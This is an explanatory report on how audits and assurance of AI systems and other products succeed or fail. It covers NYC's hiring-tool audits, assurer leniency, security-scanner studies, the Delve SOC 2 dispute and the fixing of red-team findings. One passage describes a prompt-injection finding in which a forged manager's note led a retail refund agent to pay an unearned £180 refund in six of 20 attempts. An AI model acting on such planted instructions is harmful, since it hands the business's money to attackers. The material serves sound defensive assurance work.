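The law covers automated tools that play a dominant part in decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio"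 is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can comply by publishing that number, without having to fix the tool or stop using it.

### Why so few employers posted audits

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

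The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human decision, so one employer may need an audit while another that uses the same software differently does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not apply to them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

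Of the 267 employers in the study with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate is highly uncertain because it depends on how many of the 267 the law covered. The rate would be about 50% if the law covered 10% of them, but only about 10% if it covered half.

Some employers probably did break the law, and they had a motive. The largest fine for one continuing violation would be $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit with poor ratios could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer more. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, but could not establish why.

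Selective publishing would help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the earlier sample were below 0.8, even though some auditors said that many tools on the market fall short of that level. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and the 53% includes every audit with even one ratio below 0.8.

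### How poor the published audits were

An employer can follow every rule and still publish an audit that reveals little about its hiring. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates, and the calculation left those candidates out. The effect can be large. If *a* people from a group applied, *s* of them advanced and *x* candidates are of unknown sex, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

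*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

In the example above, suppose another 50 candidates did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be between 40/150 (27%) and 90/150 (60%), and their impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the candidates with missing data are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed that these candidates had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

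The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few records of real candidates, and auditors did so in 16% of the audit reports. At least one auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function. Such an audit will nearly always find that the tool treats groups equally, because the scores don't come from the tool.

Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide bias in individual jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for an office job. The tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women for the warehouse job, and 20% of men and 30% of women for the office job. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for the warehouse job and 0.67 for the office job. Across both jobs, the tool advances 35% of men and 30% of women, so the ratio rises to 0.86. *Algorithmic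 Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its example appears to merge data across jobs and even across employers.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, whose accounts help explain these weaknesses. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the software vendor usually holds the data, and auditors struggled to get it. One auditor said the guidance on sampling was so thin that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on candidates' sex and assumed an even split.

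The interviewees also disagreed about independence. Some sold advice along with the audit, while others thought an auditor should never advise a client. In a few early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer. A small deployer would have trouble judging an auditor's independence, since the law defines independence but does not require auditors to hold a qualification.

The audits did have some benefits. According to Groves and colleagues, one client had been "frugal" with its data but gave full access after the first results indicated a problem. Other clients wrote down for the first time how their AI systems worked. These benefits came from contact with the auditor, and an applicant reading the published table would not have seen them.

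### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its public hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the test calls never reached the right department.

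The city had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. According to a Comptroller's statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. A complaint-based system cannot work well when applicants don't know they have grounds to complain.

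The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the same department will enforce the rules more aggressively under its new commissioner. If that happens, more employers will probably post audits, but stricter enforcement alone won't fix missing data or pooled records, because the rules permit both.

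New York's experience offers only limited evidence on small deployers. Wright and colleagues drew most of their sample from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, and many of the published audits came from large companies. The published audits also don't show whether discrimination fell. The law does show that requiring companies to buy audits can create a market without giving buyers much reason to pay for good ones.

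### A framework that also examines how people work

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released a broader method in January 2026. They designed it for outside assurers to use at several points in a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring.

The assurer identifies who led, designed, built, deployed and used the system, and whom it affects. A matrix shows which of these people are responsible for each stage, and an interview guide lists questions for each role. The assurer also collects data, code and documents, then uses a grading table to rate the process and the results at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends how to reach the next level.

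The lowest grade is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". That grade would have been useful in New York, where auditors without the right data could still fill in a table of ratios. At the retailer, an assurer could examine the returns folder, the refund limits and the staff's habits, but might have to give this grade if the vendor refused to share anything about how it built and tested the agent.

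The researchers tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. Interviews with four employees revealed that managers had wanted to appear active in AI and that the team had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the outcome as "building something that no one was asking for". The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Seven people took part, and a staff member who used the tool complained that they had no way to find out how it affected the people seeking housing.

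Testing the system with hostile prompts would not have uncovered either problem. But the interviews took one to two hours each, and some people without technical backgrounds struggled with the questions.

Six experienced practitioners also reviewed the framework. Most thought it was comprehensive and usable, though one found it too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Three suggested changes for companies that use someone else's AI model, as most small deployers do.

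These early tests show that the method can uncover problems, but not that it prevents them. The researchers applied their own framework, used the first trial to refine it and did not collect data on either system's results. Nobody checked afterwards whether the organisations acted on the recommendations. PwC, an accounting firm that sells AI assurance, sponsors the research centre that partly funded the work.

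### How to read a supplier's certificate

A certificate is useful to the retailer only insofar as it covers the system the retailer runs. The operations manager can check this by comparing the scope section of the vendor's report with the retailer's agent. In this hypothetical example, the vendor has held an AIUC-1 certificate since March, and the manager reads the report in November.

| What to compare | The vendor's report | The retailer's agent | What the manager should do |
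|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3.1, on the model in use in March | Version 3.4, on a newer model | Ask which version the latest quarterly test covered |
| Tools | Order lookup | Order lookup and refunds | Treat refunds as untested |
| Data | A demonstration shop with one returns policy | A folder with both a current and an outdated policy | Test the agent with the shop's own documents |
| Dates | Audit in March, latest retest in September | A model update in October | Rerun the shop's own tests |

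The report is still useful for the parts that match. If AIUC tried in September to extract other customers' addresses through the order lookup, the retailer can spend less of its budget on testing that and more on testing refunds.

Zeltser recommends that buyers ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also advises them to be suspicious of a vague scope such as "the agent", which probably won't cover what they use. He thinks an AIUC-1 certificate gives a fuller picture alongside an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the first covers the agent and the second covers the management around it.

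The manager should check that a SOC 2 report is Type 2, that it covers a recent period and that it describes the service the shop bought. The list of exceptions is worth reading even if the overall opinion is favourable. The report may exclude subcontractors, such as the developer of the underlying model. It usually lists controls that the customer must operate, which might include restricting who can change the agent's settings. If all four of the retailer's customer-service staff share an administrator password, the vendor's good report does not cover that weakness.

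In an ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the scope statement shows which offices, products and activities the auditor covered, and the statement of applicability shows which controls the vendor left out. A vendor could have its research department certified but not the team that runs customers' agents. The manager can confirm with the certification body that the certificate is genuine and current.

Since June 2026, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's free public registry have also been able to display an AIUC-1 mark there. Listing is voluntary, so a missing mark proves little.

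All of these checks require someone who knows which version of the agent the shop uses and what it can do. A vendor may refuse to show its full report to a small customer, or may ask for a confidentiality agreement first. In that case, the manager can ask whether the most recent test included this version of the agent, with the power to issue refunds, and when the test was done. If the vendor won't answer in writing, the shop should plan its own tests as if there were no certificate.

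## Whether paid assurers find and report the truth

A certificate that covers the right version of the refund agent is still worth little if the assurer examined the agent carelessly or left out what it found, and the buyer has trouble telling when this has happened. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that customers can't judge its quality even after using it.

Suppose three in ten agents like the kitchenware retailer's have a hidden fault that will cause obvious trouble within a year unless somebody repairs it. A careful assurer finds 90% of these faults, a careless one finds 30%, and clients repair whatever the assurer reports. Then 3% of the careful assurer's clients have trouble that year, compared with 21% of the careless one's. The other 79% of the careless assurer's clients have no trouble, and most of them will probably think they bought good work. Even the clients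 who do have trouble can't be sure the assurer missed the fault, because it may have arrived with a model update after the assurer left.

How much this matters depends on why the client is buying. When the retailer commissions a test to find out where its refunds are going, it wants to hear about faults, and the main danger is an assurer who saves time by not looking very hard. A vendor that needs a certificate to close a sale prefers an assurer who reports few faults, because each one means repair work and delays the sale. The retailer then relies on a certificate from an assurer the vendor chose and paid.

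### When leniency pays

Let *V* be the profit from the business an assurer keeps by being lenient, *q* the chance that somebody exposes the leniency, and *L* what the assurer would lose if that happened. Ignoring conscience, leniency pays when

*V* > *qL*

Suppose a vendor brings the assurer £5,000 of profit a year and would stay for another four years if it passes, so *V* is £20,000. Exposure would cost the assurer £500,000 in lost clients and legal bills. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss is £10,000, which is less than *V*, so leniency is profitable. At 5%, the expected loss is £25,000, which is more than *V*, so the assurer would expect to lose money by being lenient.

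For assurance of small deployers, *q* is probably very low. A customer wrongly refused a £30 refund is very unlikely to trace the mistake to an audit of the vendor 14 months earlier.

The usual defence of paid assurance is that *L* is large because an assurer depends on its reputation. This argument is good for a firm with many clients who value its strictness, since one scandal could drive them all away. It is weaker for a firm whose clients came for an easy pass. They have no reason to leave when they hear that the firm is lenient, at least until their own customers stop accepting its certificates.

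Many assurers would turn down such business even if it were profitable. But a client can shop around, and it needs to find only one assurer willing to accept it.

### How leniency empties a certificate

Suppose a reader of certificates thinks that half of all vendors are good, in the sense that their agents are reasonably safe. If an assurer passes a share *g* of good vendors and a share *b* of bad ones, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a vendor with a certificate is good:

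P(good | pass) = 0.5*g* / (0.5*g* + 0.5*b*)

If a reader is initially 50% confident that a vendor is good, a certificate from a strict assurer that passes 95% of good vendors and 20% of bad ones raises that confidence to 83% (0.475 / 0.575). A genuine certificate from a lenient assurer that passes every good vendor and 95% of bad ones raises it only to 51% (0.5 / 0.975), so it gives the reader almost no information.

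Leniency also hurts the strict assurer's clients if readers can't tell the two assurers apart. If equal numbers of vendors apply to each, a certified vendor has a 63% chance of being good. A good vendor that pays for the strict assessment therefore gives readers only 63% confidence, instead of the 83% they would have if they knew which assurer issued the certificate. It also runs a 5% risk of failing by mistake. Even an honest vendor could reasonably prefer to buy the lenient certificate.

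### What payment-card scanners missed and waived

One way to check an assurer is to give it a system whose faults are already known. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) reports such a test of the firms that certify online shops against the security standard they must meet to take card payments. Shops with more than a million transactions a year may need an on-site audit, but smaller ones rely on a quarterly outside scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. A kitchenware shop with 40 employees would very likely be one of the smaller ones.

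The researchers built a working online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the industry's rules required shops to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers then signed up for six commercial scanning services as an ordinary customer. After each service's first scan, they fixed only what it required, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws still present when the service certified the site.

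| Service | Price | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

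All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Price was a poor guide to quality, since Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's equipment and produced the same results for a sixth of the price.

Some of the failures were technical. No service noticed that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection or found the planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker insert database commands through a login form. The shop's traffic logs showed that the services had tried to find such flaws.

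A lack of skill can't explain other failures. All six services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which is grounds for failing a site under the industry's guidelines, but only two demanded a repair. Scanners 1 and 4 detected 17 flaws and required the team to fix ten. The study does not show why. The services may have wanted to keep customers, or may have disagreed with the guidelines about how serious the flaws were.

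Whatever the reason for the leniency, a customer who wants only the certificate gains from it. Scanner 2 required 21 repairs and Scanner 3 required three. If a repair takes a contractor two hours at £50 an hour, choosing Scanner 3 saves the shop £1,800, which is more than a year's fee at most of these companies. Strict scanning can also cost honest customers money. Scanner 2 raised a false alarm about the currency menu, and the researchers had to change working code to pass.

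Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real sites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have blocked certification. They assumed most of these sites had passed an official scan, since banks require one, but did not confirm it. Some of the flaws may also have appeared after a site's last scan.

### Website security seals

In *Clubbing Seals*, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues (2014) tested security seals, a product that depends even more on appearances. Websites display these badges to show visitors that an outside company has scanned the site for weaknesses. The ten providers in the study charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. Most advertised with testimonials from clients who reported sales increases of 5% to 20%, which suggests that many buyers cared more about increasing sales than about the scan.

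The researchers planted 12 flaws in an online shop and obtained seals for it from eight of the providers. The best provider found five of the 11 flaws that its service covered. Two found none because they checked only for open ports and certain files, and those checks could hardly reveal faults in the shop's own code. Three general-purpose scanning programs each found five or six of 11, so better tools were already on the market.

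The team also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. The researchers spent one working day on each site and found severe flaws in seven of the nine. In three of the four shops among them, they could order goods at any price they chose. Nine sites are too few to give a reliable rate, though sites that expect to fail seem less likely to volunteer. Another shop revealed a flaw before any test began, when the apostrophe in "don't" in the researchers' message caused a database error.

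To see whether seals at least identify careful owners, the team paired 2,238 sites that had seals with sites of similar popularity and type that didn't, and compared them on nine signs of good or bad security practice. Six showed no significant difference. Sites with seals did better on one of the other three and worse on two. They did worse, for example, at protecting their forms against forged requests, which 6% of them did, compared with 12% of the sites without seals.

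Most providers responded to an unrepaired flaw by making the seal invisible, so shoppers could not tell a site that had failed its scan from one that had never bought a seal. An attacker could tell them apart by checking the page's code every day. Over two months, the researchers saw seals appear or disappear on 333 sites.

Both studies used automated scans, and an assurer who spends a week with the refund agent should do better. The retailer can test this with the studies' method. Before the assurer arrives, its IT contractor could plant five faults in the test copy, such as a missing refund limit or a delivery date that the agent reads wrongly, and list them. An assurer who finds 90% of faults would find at least four of the five 92% of the time, while one who finds 30% would do so only 3% of the time. The test takes perhaps half a day and gives the retailer some evidence about a service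 it otherwise couldn't judge, but it works only if the retailer wants to know the answer.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports on their security controls. It was founded in 2023 and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers, saying that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed in reply that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but denied that anything was wrong with the audits.

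In March 2026 a pseudonymous writer who describes working for one of those customers published an analysis of the leaked files, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The writer counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the reports, and 492 shared the same grammatical mistake. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions and test results before the customer had described its own business.

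Standard wording could account for much of this. Delve first argues, in its *Response to misleading claims*, that compliance frameworks are standardised and most modern platforms use templates. Templates are a less convincing explanation for identical events. The leak included 259 Type 2 reports, which cover several months of operation, and DeepDelver found that every one recorded no security incident, no significant change in key staff and no departing customer. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers in the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be only 7%. At 90%, it would be about one in 700 billion.

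However, these were drafts. The second part of Delve's defence is that licensed auditors test the controls independently and alone issue the final reports. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the drafts largely unchanged. The repeated text is strong evidence that somebody filled in conclusions in advance, but it doesn't prove what the auditors did afterwards. Comparing the signed reports with the auditors' working papers would settle that.

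The two sides also disagree about who the auditors were. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months used one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient, and calls them Indian certification mills with American shell companies. Delve denies this, describes the audit firms in its network as established and accredited, and points out that customers may bring their own auditor. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, the Delve customer Scape described its auditor, Accorp, as peer-reviewed under the American accounting profession's scheme. Scape maintained that its security controls existed regardless of what Delve had done, and began arranging a new independent review.

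A platform that refers many clients to a few auditors creates a problem even if everyone is honest. An auditor who gives an ordinary client a failing report risks losing that client's fee, but if a platform sends the auditor 200 clients a year, failing some of them may risk losing all 200, so *V* is far larger.

According to DeepDelver, Delve first offered a SOC 2 report for $15,000, then came down to $13,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. DeepDelver says the software supplied finished policies, ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that had never happened, which the customer could accept with a click. Some of the policies described protections the customer didn't have, but it adopted them anyway because it had no time to rewrite them.

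The company later sent potential clients questionnaire answers describing tests that nobody had carried out, and didn't tell them so. Many large companies never opened the report. Others asked for the evidence behind it, and some of those deals collapsed. This is one anonymous account, though it is more credible because it embarrasses its writer. It describes a customer who could see that the certificate was hollow but kept using it because it helped win sales.

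Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on April 3, The Tech reported. In a written statement, Delve accused the writer of fabricating claims, cherry-picking screenshots and ignoring more than 600 automated tests on its platform. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed Delve from its directory. Customers including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*.

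Kaushik also conceded that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short, which admits poor service but not fraud. The company dropped some auditors from its network and offered customers free repeat audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

The dispute has also reached the courts. ComplianceHub (2026) describes the lawsuits that followed a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. One lawsuit, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, names Delve and the developer of a software tool involved in the case as co-defendants. The claim against Delve is only an allegation.

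A breach at a certified company also doesn't show that a bad certificate caused it, because companies with excellent audits get hacked too. The plaintiffs would need evidence that a proper audit would have found the weakness the attackers used, and that the company would have repaired it in time.

### How the accounting profession responded

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a very similar problem, though it doesn't mention Delve. Carl Mayes, vice president for ethics and firm quality at the AICPA (the accountants' body behind the SOC 2 rules), believes some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside compliance platforms and don't apply the professional judgement the standards require.

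The AICPA relies mainly on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work. Under guidance issued in May 2026, reviewers must find out how a firm uses such platforms, whether it finishes audits implausibly fast and whether it adapts them to each client. If something looks wrong, they should compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming", which can lead to outside checks on the firm. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact review teams early in each review to help them choose engagements.

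This raises *q* for a firm that copies many of its reports. A reviewer needs at least two copied reports in the sample to notice the copying. If half of a firm's reports are copies, a random sample of five will include at least two of them 81% of the time. If only a tenth are copies, the chance is 8%. Reviewers used to open a single file, which could hardly have revealed copying, and the Journal of Accountancy acknowledges that one file is often not enough.

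Firms normally choose and pay their own peer reviewers, subject to approval by the body that runs the scheme. Reviewers therefore have the same incentive to be lenient that assurers have with their clients, though they answer to that body and the AICPA has experts re-examine some of their work.

### An experiment that changed who paid

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more truthful reports comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state requires certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and under the original system each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the state's regulator.

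About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

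Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is consistent with auditors trying to pass plants without attracting attention.

These figures show that a real certificate can be very weak evidence of compliance. Before reading any audit, a well-informed official would have given a plant a 41% chance of complying. Auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants, and even if every violation they reported was genuine, only 41 of those 93 were within the limit. A clean report therefore raised the official's confidence from 41% to 44% at most.

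The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants in the reformed group. Their reports changed depending on who hired them and who checked their work, even though they used the same instruments, so a lack of skill can't have been the main problem.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and mostly at the plants that had been polluting the most. The improvement was modest, but it is important to the argument because the experiment didn't supply any new equipment or advice. The plants seem to have cleaned up because the regulator, which could shut them down, would now see accurate numbers. Truthful reports might have changed much less if they had gone to a reader without that power.

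The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the design can't show how much each one contributed. In the formula, random assignment and central payment cut *V* to nearly zero, because an auditor could no longer win or lose a plant's business. The repeat measurements raised *q*.

### Current remedies for AI assurance

Governments and standards bodies know that buyers struggle to judge AI assurance. The UK government's 2025 roadmap lists quality among the market's main problems, because standards are immature and no recognised qualification separates good assurers from bad ones. The government considered certifying professionals, certifying assurers' methods and accrediting firms, and chose to start with professionals. It plans for a group of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later lead to professional certification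 or a register.

Singapore has chosen to accredit the firms that test AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the requirements for bodies that certify companies' management of AI. It builds on an older standard, which forbids certification bodies from certifying a management system within two years of advising on it. The older standard also states that being paid by clients is a threat to a certifier's impartiality.

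| Remedy | Business kept by leniency (*V*) | Chance of exposure (*q*) | Loss if exposed (*L*) | Who picks and pays the assurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK professional code, later certification | Unchanged | Little change unless somebody inspects members' work | Higher if members can lose their status | The client |
| Singapore's accreditation of testers | Unchanged | Higher if the accreditor rechecks results | Higher, since a tester could lose accreditation | The client |
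| ISO/IEC 42006 | Lower for certifiers that also sold advice | Somewhat higher | Higher, for the same reason | The client |
| AICPA's tougher peer review | Unchanged | Higher, mainly for large-scale copying | Higher | The client |
| Gujarat's reforms | Close to zero | Much higher | Little change | A central body |

Neither the remedies for AI assurance nor the accountants' reforms change who picks and pays the assurer. A code or an accreditation scheme should still help with skill, a real problem in a field this young, by removing some assurers who don't know how to test an agent. But approval didn't guarantee adequate payment-card scans. Four of the six services had the industry council's approval, which required them to pass a supervised test on a flawed site, and all four certified the researchers' shop despite its serious flaws.

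The repeat measurements would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reforms to copy. If an assurer ran 300 test conversations with a vendor's agent and invented or altered a tenth of the results, a second tester who reran 20 of them at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one false result. The vendor would have to keep a copy of the exact version tested, and the second tester would have to run each case several times because the agent's answers vary. An accreditation body could require these repeat tests without changing how anyone pays.

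Random assignment is harder to transfer. One competent laboratory can measure soot about as well as another, but a firm that is good at testing hiring software may know little about refunds. A central body could instead choose at random from a short list of suitable assurers. Somebody would also have to run the fund, and no regulator has the authority or an obvious reason to do that for a refund agent. An insurer that covers the agent's losses, or a group of shops that use the same agent, would have a better reason than the vendor to choose a strict assurer. AIUC partly fits this description, since it bears some of the losses on the agents it insures but still earns money from the vendors it passes.

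Until something of that kind exists, the retailer can ask a vendor whether a compliance platform introduced it to its assurer, who chose the assurer, and what share of the assurer's clients fail at the first attempt. If half of vendors are good, the strict assurer in the earlier example would fail 42% of applicants and the lenient one 2.5%. A low failure rate doesn't prove leniency, because strict assurers may attract better-prepared clients, but an assurer that has never failed anyone should have to explain why.

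## What happens after the report arrives

The refund agent stays as faulty as before until somebody acts on the report, however careful and honest the assurer was. Suppose a red team sends the kitchenware retailer nine findings. In the most serious one, the agent accepted a forged manager's note and refunded £180 for a set of pans that nobody had sent back. The trick worked in six of 20 attempts.

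Someone now has to understand the finding, decide whether it matters, work out who can change the system, make the change, test it, and watch in case the fault returns. At the retailer, the operations manager and the IT contractor have to do all of this alongside their other work.

### Understanding the finding and deciding whether it matters

The contractor should first repeat the attack on the test copy and check that the refund log records a payment, which would rule out a false report. Six successes in 20 attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. The uncertainty hardly matters, because even at 12%, a customer who tried three times would have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once.

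In a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems), one in five respondents complained that test reports lack the depth needed to understand the risk or decide what to fix first (Business Wire, *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, 2026). An operations manager with no security background would probably struggle more to do either.

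The tester's severity rating is only a starting point, because the tester doesn't know the shop's margins or customers. If 20 customers a month used the forged-note trick to take £180 each, the shop would lose £3,600 a month, more than twice what wrong refunds cost it now. Another finding, that the agent sometimes quotes the wrong delivery day, might affect 200 customers but require only a few apologies. The manager could reasonably leave that one for later, but should write down the reason and a review date so that people can tell in six months whether the shop accepted the risk or forgot about it.

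### Finding someone who can change the system

The retailer is most likely to get stuck at this step. It can't retrain the model that treats the forged note as genuine, and the vendor can't either if it rents the model from a developer. The retailer has no contract with that developer. The vendor could forward the retailer's complaint to the developer and report back weeks later without a fix.

A complete repair may not exist. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's cyber security agency, compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. The refund agent is an example, since it can pay refunds and the customer can't. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy in ordinary software, but the NCSC considers language models "inherently confusable". It recommends reducing the likelihood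 of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports two more reasons for delay, drawn from interviews with security vendors. Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks blamed divided ownership, since AI projects often involve engineering, legal, procurement and business teams. Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com said developers know how to repair a database flaw but have no established procedure for prompt injection, so they hesitate even when the severity is clear. The retailer has fewer departments, but its manager, contractor and vendor each know only part of the system.

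### How often Cobalt's clients fix AI flaws

Cobalt publishes the most detailed figures on what clients do with AI findings. The data come from its own customers, and Cobalt gains if readers decide they need more testing, but a research firm, the Cyentia Institute, analyses the data independently. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reported that clients had fixed 21% of the serious flaws that testers found in AI applications. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) put the rate at 38%, still the lowest of any type of test. The rate for APIs was 77%, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

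The two AI rates use the same severity levels, high and critical, but they don't measure two separate years. The first covers AI tests from 2022, when Cobalt began them, to early 2025. The second comes from five years of data, which probably include most of the same tests. If half of the AI findings in the newer data were new, and clients had fixed no more of the old ones, they would have fixed about 55% of the new ones. Clients may instead have fixed more of the old findings.

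The typical time to fix a serious AI flaw also rose, from 19 days to 36. Cobalt considers this a good sign, arguing that clients fixed the easy flaws first and have moved on to harder ones. Late repairs of old flaws would also raise the typical time. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, partly because the sample may be small. The 2025 report on AI applications doesn't give the number of findings, but its percentages for the types found in 2024 are consistent with a total as low as 165, about 53 of them serious.

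Flaws inside models, which clients often can't fix directly, don't fully explain the low fix rate. Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the rate largely to them in Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. But in SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), he also acknowledged that many findings were older application flaws or missing checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Two ordinary web flaws, SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting (malicious code saved in a web page), made up 29% of the findings in AI applications in 2024. A competent web developer can repair both without changing the model.

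Cobalt also reports that the typical client fixes 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure isn't comparable to the 38%. Wade Baker of Cyentia explains in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026) that the 86% counts each client once, while pooling all clients' findings gives a rate of about 50%. For example, if nine clients each fix nine of ten findings and a tenth fixes 69 of 210, the typical client has fixed 90% of its findings, but the ten together have fixed only half.

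### Whether small firms fix faster

In Cobalt's data, small firms fix a larger share of serious findings than large firms do, and fix them faster. Cobalt's *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) reports that small companies resolved 81% of serious findings and large ones 60%. Firms with 100 or fewer employees took a median of 27 days to fix them, while firms with more than 5,000 took 61, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025). A small firm may have fewer systems to repair and need approval from fewer people.

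However, these figures cover all types of test, and a small firm that buys penetration tests may well be a software company that can edit its own code, unlike the retailer, which can't edit the agent's code. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting in the Software Industry* gives a half-life for high-risk findings of 38 days in software and 84 days in retail, so the retailer's sector is a disadvantage even if its size helps.

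### Turning half-lives into exposure

A half-life is the time it takes to fix half of all findings, including those that are still open. The average time to fix leaves out findings that haven't been fixed. If the retailer fixed three of its nine findings in a day each and ignored the other six, its average would be one day.

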